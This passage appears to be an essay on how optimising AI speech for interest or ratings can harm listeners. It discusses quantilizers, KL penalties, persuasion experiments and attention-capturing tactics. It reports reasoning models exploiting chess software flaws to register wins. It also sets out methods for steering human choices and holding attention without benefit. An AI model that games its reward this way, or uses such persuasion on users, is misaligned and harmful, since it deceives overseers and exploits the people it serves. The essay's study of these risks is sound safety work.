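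Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of what people really want. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, for example by stopping training early. They also think strong Goodhart is the plausible default for such systems, because a measure of human preferences leaves out many things and the error can grow along any of them.

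The first claim seems right for the speech model, where an observer who has heard only ordinary talk can't know that the peak lies near 1,500 utterances. The claim about the default is weaker. It generalises from theorems about particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and listeners' errors might be light-tailed. The conclusion is also hard to apply, because someone who can't locate the turning point doesn't know where to put the limit either.

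*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but points out that even if it is, it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. How much optimisation it takes to cause harm is a separate question. Similarly, a proof that the maximally interesting speaker is harmful would not show whether a merely excellent speaker is.

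### What happened when researchers optimised language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is a well-known attempt to measure the effect. A reward model is a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. In these experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller proxy models learned from its ratings. The experimenters then optimised answers to score well on the proxies. At first both scores rose, but with more optimisation the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score's curve has the same general shape as the benefit curve in the speech model, though its decline was gradual and involved no single catastrophic answer.

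The 2022 work also explains how a proxy can pick up the wrong feature. Suppose better answers tend to be longer because they are more informative. A proxy may then learn to reward length, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better.

These curves come from an earlier generation of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warns that its formulas may not hold for models that can. Later models have come closer to deliberate manipulation. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models were told to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register wins.

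Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, adapted a search method to find extreme outputs of reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed error. This is mildly good news, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data and that future sources of reward might have them. The finding also fits poorly with the 2022 curves, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't make the true score fall under optimisation. Perhaps the errors aren't independent, and proxies tend to overrate answers that are bad in particular ways. The two projects used different models and methods, though, so comparing them can't settle this.

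### Choosing at random from the top

If hard search causes the trouble, one repair is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this idea as the *quantilizer*. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her paper, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

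A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of acts, such as the things people say. It ranks them by a measure such as interest, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how common each was in the base distribution. With $q = 0.01$, it makes a remark drawn from the most interesting 1% of human remarks. With $q = 1$, it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that picks the most interesting thing anyone would say.

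Its main property has a short proof, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out along with related results. Write $\gamma(a)$ for the probability of act $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An act in the top fraction has $Q(a) = \gamma(a)/q$, an act on the boundary has at most that, and every other act has $Q(a) = 0$. So no act becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Then

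$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the system imitated people. This bound is useful because it covers even harms that the designers never thought of, as long as ordinary people rarely cause them.

In the speech model, let the cost be 1 for a harmful utterance and 0 for any other. People produce a harmful utterance once in 100,000, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ produces one at most once in 1,000. In this model it produces them exactly that often, because harmful utterances are always in the top 1%. The listener's expected benefit is about 1.9 per utterance, compared with 1.1 from the speaker who picks the best of ten. The quantilizer is also a large improvement on the speaker who compares a million utterances and harms the listener nearly every time.

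But a system that produces 1,000 utterances a day would still produce about one harmful utterance a day. Raising $q$ to 0.1 cuts this to one every ten days. Even plain imitation gives one every hundred days, and no setting of $q$ can make a quantilizer safer than the people it imitates.

Whether one harmful utterance a day is tolerable depends on how long the harm lasts. If it is temporary, the listener gains far more from the other 999 utterances than the harmful one takes away. If a single compelling utterance can start a habit that the listener never breaks, averaging over the day makes little sense. At that rate per user, a company with a million users would also produce a million harmful utterances a day.

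The weak human speaker was safe for much the same reason. An utterance's chance of appearing among $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in one, so picking the best of ten makes no utterance more than ten times as likely. A dinner guest who chooses this way obeys roughly the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$.

### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound works for rare harms, but some harms in ordinary conversation are common. Suppose malicious gossip makes up one remark in 100 and is nearly always among the most interesting. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer can gossip up to 100 times as often as the base distribution, so every remark could be gossip without exceeding the bound. For harms like this, searching less hard doesn't help much unless someone also improves the measure or removes the harmful remarks from the base distribution.

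The bound also depends on what counts as one act. If a quantilizer chooses each remark separately, each can be up to 100 times as likely as in human talk. A manipulative conversation of ten remarks could then be up to $100^{10}$ times as likely, so the bound is useless against harm that builds up over a conversation. The designers could avoid this by treating the whole conversation as a single act, similar to Carey's tests, where the quantilizer's options are whole ways of behaving. But then they need a reliable base distribution of entire conversations, including how listeners respond, which is harder to obtain than a distribution of remarks.

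Carey also examines when a quantilizer guarantees good results overall, beyond limiting one kind of harm. If interest never understates benefit, and in ordinary talk overstates it by $k$ on average, then the quantilizer's expected benefit is at least its expected interest minus $k/q$. Taylor showed that no other strategy has a better guarantee under this kind of assumption. The guarantee can still be weak, since with $q = 0.01$, an average overstatement of only 0.05 allows expected benefit to be 5 below expected interest. If interest might be wrong by any amount in either direction, as with normal errors, Carey shows that only plain imitation has a guarantee.

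His experiments gave mixed results. In each of three simulated tasks, he rewarded the system for something that differed from what he wanted. For example, he rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to move forward without falling. In all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the reward scored well on it but badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. But only one setting in the robot task did substantially better than simple imitation of human players, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The experiments were small and are now old, so they are weak evidence of how a quantilized language model would perform. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

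### Penalties for straying from the base distribution

Developers of language models commonly use something that looks similar. They start with a base model, train it to earn a reward learned from human feedback, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(Q\,\|\,\gamma) = \sum_a Q(a)\,\ln\frac{Q(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

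KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each act has become, and both the averaging and the logarithm can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a system talks exactly like people except that it produces the harmful utterance once in 100 times instead of once in 100,000. Its KL divergence from human talk is about 0.06, while picking the most interesting of ten ordinary remarks gives about 1.4. By this measure, making the harmful utterance a thousand times as likely is a far smaller departure from human talk than choosing words with normal care. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could never make that change, because it limits each act separately, to at most 100 times its human probability.

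Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors. Some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. Roughly, such a policy behaves normally most of the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous undeserved reward. Rarer outputs incur a larger KL penalty, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, and under a heavy tail the reward grows faster. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty allows optimal policies to reach arbitrarily high usefulness.

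If interest has a ceiling, so does the reward, and the heavy-tailed theorem doesn't strictly apply to the speaker. But the example of the harmful utterance still holds, because it needs only one utterance interesting enough to outweigh a small penalty. Carey reports a related weakness, unlimited worst-case losses, in systems that choose one act to maximise a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to people.

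### What a quantilized speaker gives up

A quantilizer can only do what people in its base distribution already do. If one researcher in a million would propose the right experiment, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ proposes it at most once in 10,000 tries. This seriously limits an AI meant to make discoveries, so developers have a reason to lower $q$ until the protection is gone.

For conversation the loss seems much smaller. People already produce plenty of good talk, and a companion who drew every remark from the most interesting 1% of it would be better company than almost anyone. If no harmful utterances existed, the speaker who compares a million would give the listener 3.4, while the quantilizer would give 1.9. Giving up that difference to guard against harmful utterances seems reasonable, at least to someone who isn't competing for listeners against a less cautious speaker.

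In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to a broader worry raised by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so a future optimised for something slightly different would contain almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith thinks the nearest thing to a formal argument for this is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree on the cases people normally meet but disagree across the far larger space that an extreme search covers. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong values should then be about as good, by the right values, as an option picked at random.

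Carlsmith worries that this argument isn't specific to machines, since people's values also differ from one another. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday choices but would aim for very different extremes. If a small difference in values is fatal under extreme optimisation, Carlsmith asks how many people's values would also be fatal. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with great power, or even their own future selves after reading a persuasive book.

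One could accept that conclusion and apply the case for limiting search to people as well as to AI, or find it absurd and infer that small differences in values often do little harm. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than the argument implies, and he doesn't regard the argument as airtight. His objection counts against the general claim that any imperfect measure becomes disastrous under enough search. It has less force against the speech example, which depends on whether listeners make a particular kind of error.

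A wise person's judgement of what makes good conversation would be a better proxy than interest, but a speaker who searched a million utterances for the highest score might find that judgement's weak points too.

Carlsmith also mentions that human values might saturate, so that once people have a certain amount of what they want for themselves, more of it matters less. He asks whether an AI's values could be made to do the same. The speaker would then have no reason to be more interesting once it was interesting enough. This would help only if it chose an ordinary remark that met the threshold instead of the most extreme one, and somebody would have to set the threshold.

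## How well listeners resist speakers better than any human

The harmful utterance in the speech model was an assumption, and listeners may be too well defended for anything like it to exist. People have always had to deal with others trying to talk them into things. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that this history gave people some protection, but argues that the protection is only about as strong as it had to be against human speakers.

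### The producer of highly rated sentences

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) recommended having two AI systems argue against each other and having a person decide who won. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky described a simpler arrangement in which an AI outputs English sentences and seeks high ratings from a human operator, who rates each sentence from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems. This is close to the speech norm, but the operator is trying to judge value, so the rating should be a better proxy for value than interest is.

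Yudkowsky expected such an AI to go wrong even if its only goal were a high rating for its next sentence and it didn't seize control of the rating button. He thought people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones would fail if an AI searched hard enough for sentences they would rate highly. Human brains evolved in an arms race with what he calls politicians, people who used argument for their own ends, and that would have left human judgement roughly strong enough to resist the politicians of the time.

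The machine is worth having only if its sentences earn higher ratings than a person's would. In Yudkowsky's view, it is therefore already searching harder against human judgement than people do. He thought that if it searches hard enough against that judgement, it will very probably "break the brain behind it", in ways nobody can describe beforehand.

Yudkowsky compared this to an early search engine that ranks web pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". This works at first, because the pages that mention omelets most are usually about omelets. Then spammers write pages that repeat the word hundreds of times above an advertisement for Viagra. No such pages existed when the engine's designers looked at the web, but spammers can invent new kinds of pages. His other example was Rowhammer, an attack that alters a computer's memory by repeatedly writing to the memory beside it. Someone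 who read the attack's code without knowing the trick would see no reason for it to work.

The inference from higher ratings to harder search is a weak step in the argument. A pharmacist's advice about medicines would get better ratings than a neighbour's, even though the pharmacist hasn't searched for customers' weak points. An AI could likewise earn high ratings by knowing more. But knowledge can raise ratings only so far, and an AI that keeps seeking higher ones will eventually have to get them some other way. The argument also gives no threshold for how much search is too much, so we can't use it to judge whether a speaker somewhat better than any human is already dangerous.

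### Replies to Yudkowsky

Ngo agreed with the argument and thought it was a reason to value debate. An opponent who points out the flaws in a misleading argument may help people judge more complicated arguments than they could alone. In his post, he compared this to the board game Go, where one game between two very strong players is evidence about many games they didn't play, because each player would have exploited a bad move. He expected debate to fail eventually, but hoped it would first help researchers find a method that works for stronger systems. He had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

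Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted the comparison with Go. Everyone knows the rules of Go and how to score a game, so players only need help with the search for good moves. Debate requires people who can recognise good arguments, and if people have exploitable weaknesses, the search for winning arguments will tend to find those too. An argument might also change the judge in a way that a Go stone can't change the layout of the board.

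The commenter William_S suggested having the AI output single steps of a mathematical proof, which the operator would check without seeing the earlier steps. A harder proof needs more steps, but each step can stay simple enough for a person to judge. He didn't know whether arguments on other subjects could be split up like this. Enjoyable conversation probably can't be, because a joke depends on its set-up and the harm from a speaker who keeps people listening too long is spread over the whole evening.

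A commenter, Ofer, suggested that human-level search might be enough, since many copies of a human-level system could do very useful work together. Ofer then questioned this, because training a system to be both human-level and aligned may be harder than training one to get the maximum rating by breaking the operator. The suggestion also depends on what "human-level" covers. A speaker with no more skill than a person can still write much faster, and that speed matters a great deal.

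### Why people are hard to fool

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from the fact that speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners lost more than they gained, listening would not be worthwhile. But people communicate all the time, so they must adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. The paper compares this to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll without worrying about collisions but casually watch everyone else's path and pay more attention when someone is walking erratically.

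Part of this vigilance is judging whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. But people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training or when the liars are three-year-olds. Reputation protects listeners better, because a speaker who deals with the same people repeatedly has something to lose by deceiving them.

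Listeners also check what the speaker says against their own beliefs. Understanding a remark brings some related beliefs to mind, and if the remark contradicts any of them, the listener stops to think. The check covers only those few beliefs, since going through everything one knows would take far too long. A speaker can influence the check by reminding the listener of other beliefs that support the claim. Ordinary honest argument works this way, but the same method might let a speaker with vast knowledge get past the check by choosing what the listener thinks about.

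People seem to check claims harder when the answer matters to them. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true or false. When distracted at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if people believe what they hear by default. Other researchers later used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the effect disappeared. This is reassuring about important claims, but less so about entertaining talk, where people may have little reason to check.

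Hugo Mercier, who worked with Sperber on this theory, has since argued that people are hard to fool. Mercier (2017) reviewed the evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* and concluded that people check whether messages are plausible and trust sources according to their competence and goodwill. Mercier also thinks that advertisers, preachers and propagandists mostly fail, and that people more often reject valuable messages than accept false ones. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) likewise describes mechanisms that lead people to reject messages that clash with their beliefs. In *Book Review*, on Traditions of Conflict, a reviewer of a later book by Mercier agrees that people have greatly exaggerated how gullible the average person is, but isn't persuaded that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful.

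Mercier and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Both think that human judgement developed to cope with human speakers, and Mercier accepts that modern sources of information can expose it to conditions it isn't suited to. His evidence that persuasion usually fails comes from people trying to persuade other people, so finding out what happens with a stronger speaker would require building one and testing it.

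### Champions against chatbots

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran such a test in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from the participant and a reply to each. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

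The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to elite debaters. Some were the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a three-week persuasion tournament. Others were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

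| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

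AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a larger effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The last row of the table comes from the second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

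In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, increased them by 21.3 pence.

### Speed and length

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI models restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error under two points either way.

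The AI's advantage over the best human persuaders seems to come from how much it can write, rather than from finding words that no human could have found. Ordinary norms take for granted that limited time and effort will restrict how much a speaker can say. Formal debates give both sides the same speaking time because they are contests, but ordinary conversation has hardly needed a rule about how many arguments one person may give another in a quarter of an hour, and has none.

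The restriction seems to work mainly by reducing how much information the AI gives. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or listeners might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. More claims also make the listener more likely to hear the one argument that works on them. If that is the reason, the AI would be searching for the best argument after all, by trying arguments on the listener one after another.

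The number of claims doesn't explain everything, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with them. It also had longer conversations, averaging 6.4 turns to the debaters' 4.7. The champion debaters may therefore have been more persuasive than the AI per claim and per turn.

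Typing also slowed the human persuaders more than talking would have. Over six turns, an unrestricted AI writes about 1,800 words, which a person could say in about 12 minutes. The experimenters also disabled pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers. A debater who could talk or paste would narrow the gap in volume, and perhaps in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that speaking may make people more or less persuasive. The experimenters didn't vary speed and length separately, so we can't tell from their results which matters more.

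Even so, the restricted AI is a strong speaker. It tied with some of the world's best debaters after they had trained for the task, and a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. A community that limited every AI to human speed and message length would still have champion-level persuaders talking to anyone at any hour, which has never happened before.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), from an earlier project led by Hackenburg, compared ways of making language models more persuasive. Where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern if people value argument because it helps them reach the truth.

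The 2026 experiments suggest that false claims go unchecked because listeners are poor at detecting them. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, so a false claim seems to have persuaded about as well as a true one. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Vigilance towards content relies on what the listener already believes, and most people have few beliefs about the details of a policy that they could check a statistic against.

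A persuasive AI doesn't have to be inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. This difference came from the models, not the listeners, so audiences may have to rely on developers for accuracy because they can't enforce it themselves.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can persuade people to adopt such beliefs, while earlier work had used conversations with AI to reduce them. If a speaker can persuade listeners of either a claim or its opposite, their agreement is weak evidence of which one is true.

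Listeners resist persuasion better when they know what the speaker wants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings. One explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate. A more specific warning also told participants which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which merely labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The theory of epistemic vigilance may explain why, since a label identifies the speaker but not the speaker's intentions. A similar warning about the maximally interesting speaker would be harder to write, because that speaker has no side to argue for. The warning could only tell listeners that the AI wants to be interesting, and most of them would see that as a reason to listen.

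### How far this is from overriding judgement

An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for a 14-minute conversation, but the listeners kept their judgement. About half of those who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to an AI. The others may simply have heard good arguments that were new to them, which is a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

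Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants the same questions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. When participants were asked about 4.5 months later to divide another £1, those who had talked to an AI did not give detectably more to charity than the control group. If the AI had overridden people's judgement, more of its effect would presumably have lasted.

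Persuasion may level off, too. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about four points. If each four-point gain took the same proportional increase, the next would take about 115 claims, or 19 in every reply, and few people would read them. So the listener's reading speed will limit a speaker that relies on volume well before it gains anything like control. The 2025 *Levers* project also cites earlier work in which larger models brought diminishing returns in the persuasiveness of single political messages.

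Yudkowsky could answer that these models hardly searched. Hackenburg and colleagues told them to provide information in the policy conversations, and nobody had them compare a million possible replies for their effect on one listener. In the speech model, a speaker could also look safe at one level of search and become harmful at a higher one, with little warning in between. The experiments therefore don't refute his argument, but they do show that a speaker can beat every human persuader it meets without causing anything like the breakdown he predicts. This counts against the idea that human judgement fails as soon as a speaker exceeds the human range.

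The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about subjects they hadn't picked. People who would never sign up for such a conversation might resist more, and a friend or family doctor might persuade better than any debater. On the other hand, repeated conversations could make an AI more persuasive, because an effect that fades over months could be renewed the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

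All these experiments measured what people believed or gave, while the maximally interesting speaker only needs their attention. Their results include one small hint about attention. Participants could leave after the second turn, and conversations with the restricted AI ran for more turns than those with the coached debaters, even though the AI's messages were about as short as the debaters' and took almost as long to arrive.

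## How speech can hold attention without serving the listener

People can't know whether a remark is worth hearing until they have heard it, so they decide whether to keep listening from signs that usually come with worthwhile talk: it tells them something new, it helps with a problem they have, or they are already enjoying it. Listeners, like speakers, therefore use interest as a proxy for worth. A speaker who can produce these signs without benefiting listeners will still hold their attention.

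Talk of danger can hold attention even when it doesn't help the listener. A parent who hears about meningitis at the local school stops to listen, and should, because ignoring a real danger is much worse than listening to a false alarm. But a speaker can also hold that parent's attention for an hour by talking about illnesses that almost no child catches, or disasters on another continent that the parent can do nothing about.

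Outrage normally alerts people that somebody has broken a rule they rely on, and it motivates them to object. In a village of 200 people, serious offences are fairly rare and the neighbours can usually do something about them. A speaker who can choose from the misconduct of eight billion people can present a new offender every minute, and the listener will never meet any of them.

Praise is useful when it is selective. If a strict editor likes a paragraph, the writer learns something about how to write the next one. A speaker who praises every paragraph doesn't help the writer tell which ones are good, but the praise is still pleasant, and the writer may keep coming back for it.

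An unanswered question holds attention because the answer is often worth having and takes little effort to get. Scheherazade, the storyteller in *One Thousand and One Nights*, stops each night before her story ends, so the king spares her life to hear the rest. The king gets good stories, but a speaker can also hold attention with a question whose answer is worthless, or by raising two new questions for each one it answers.

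Unpredictable rewards keep animals trying too. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that when pigeons got food after a varying number of pecks, they pecked fast and kept going long after the food stopped. Persistence makes sense for an animal looking for food, because a good spot can yield nothing for a while. A speaker can exploit this persistence by being dull most of the time and wonderful now and then, since the listener never knows when the next good remark will come.

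A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial signal that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which looks little like a gull and provides no food. Pecking at red things served chicks well because the only red thing nearby was usually a parent's bill. This is an example of extremal Goodhart in an animal, and a speaker who could search widely enough might find things to say that hold attention in a similar way without serving the listener. But the chicks' preference for the rod was moderate, and a chick's pecking is much simpler than a person's interest in a conversation.

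### When longer listening means lower welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why online platforms can go wrong even when they want their users to be happy. A party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host sees only how much the guest eats, and so can't tell whether to refill the bowl. Platforms have a similar problem because they see mostly how long people stay.

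Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who reads one item after another. Each item is worth $v$ on average while the user still has an appetite for more, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if spent on something else. After each item, the appetite survives with probability $q$. Each item also has a probability $p$ of triggering an impulse to take the next one without stopping to think. They call $p$ the content's "moreishness".

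A session has two phases. The appetite lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each of these gives the user a net benefit of $v - W$. After that the user would like to leave but can't do so until an item fails to trigger the impulse, which takes $p/(1-p)$ further items on average. Each of those costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected length $T$ and the expected welfare $S$ are therefore

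$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as $E[S]$ isn't negative. If it would be, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and let only the moreishness change.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items read | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 |

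The session gets longer while the user gets less out of it, until the user abruptly quits. A platform could also have reached 14 items by keeping $p$ at zero and making the content interesting for longer, with $q$ at about 0.93. Welfare would then be 7 instead of 1. Someone who sees only session length can't tell the two cases apart.

Moreish content can raise welfare if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when $p$ is about 0.9 and the session lasts between 18 and 19 items. The benefit curve in the speech model has the same shape, since a stronger search first helps the listener and then harms them.

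The equations also bear on the objection that the most interesting speech might simply be true, funny and useful. Setting welfare to zero gives the longest session the listener will accept, which is $v/(W(1-q))$ items. A speaker who wants as much attention as possible therefore has a good reason to raise $v$ and $q$, which makes it more worth listening to. But if the speaker can also adjust $p$, it will raise $p$ until the listener is no better off than if they had done something else. The higher $v$ and $q$ are, the more time it can waste before reaching that point. In the example with $q$ at 0.93, raising $p$ this far stretches the session from 14 items to 21 and cuts the welfare from 7 to zero.

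Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can predict how a visit will turn out on average, which is why nobody in the model ends up below zero. A new user can't make that prediction and may end up below zero, as may someone who always wrongly expects to stop after ten minutes. The model also holds $p$ constant throughout a session, though people get tired. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote it for feeds of posts and videos, so applying it to conversation means treating each of the speaker's messages as an item.

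A preregistered audit of Twitter suggests that its feed did not match what users wanted. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with those that users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them.

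This last finding is about political tweets, so the algorithm may have done better with sport or jokes. But it still favoured political tweets that users didn't prefer to the alternative, even though it could only choose from tweets people had already written. A speaker that writes its own material has many more options than that algorithm did.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but may have shown users more of what they already agreed with. What users say they want is also a proxy, but a platform can't score better on it just by keeping them from leaving.

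### Searching for inputs that steer people

A search can also find ways to influence people that no designer thought of. In two experiments from before today's AI models, a program searched for inputs that would have a particular effect, and the researchers then tested those inputs on people.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict what people would do in a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network, because training it on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new players.

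In each round of the game, a player picks the left or right square and sees a happy face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tries to make the player favour one square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 players chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

In simulations, the adversary did this mainly through timing. It put rewards on the square it favoured when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Once a player had settled on the favoured square, the adversary rewarded that choice only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the player's choices. The equal-rewards rule looks fair but did little to protect players, because it limited the amount of reward and not its timing.

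Dezfouli and colleagues tried two other tasks. In one, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By rearranging the order of the shapes, the adversary raised average mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In the other, players could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to make money returned a lot at first to win the players' trust, then kept more and more, and returned nothing in the last round. The technique also works for good aims, since another adversary, trained to make the earnings equal, narrowed the gap between the two sides.

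The two-square game comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether mathematical models of choice influence people better than psychological rules of thumb do. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) reports that the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. One entry rewarded its favoured square in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps, and interrupted the pattern whenever the player chose the other square. That is nearly the opposite of an unpredictable reward, so a speaker may have more than one way to keep people coming back.

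In the second experiment, reported in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences instead of rewards. They scanned five people's brains while they read 1,000 six-word sentences, and used GPT2-XL, an early language model, to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to any sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

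In three people the researchers hadn't scanned before, the high-scoring sentences raised the response by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences, and the low-scoring ones cut it by 97.5%. A second version, which presented the sentences in blocks to four more people, found a rise of only 12.9% and a drop of 56.6%. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain because so few people took part and the results differed so much.

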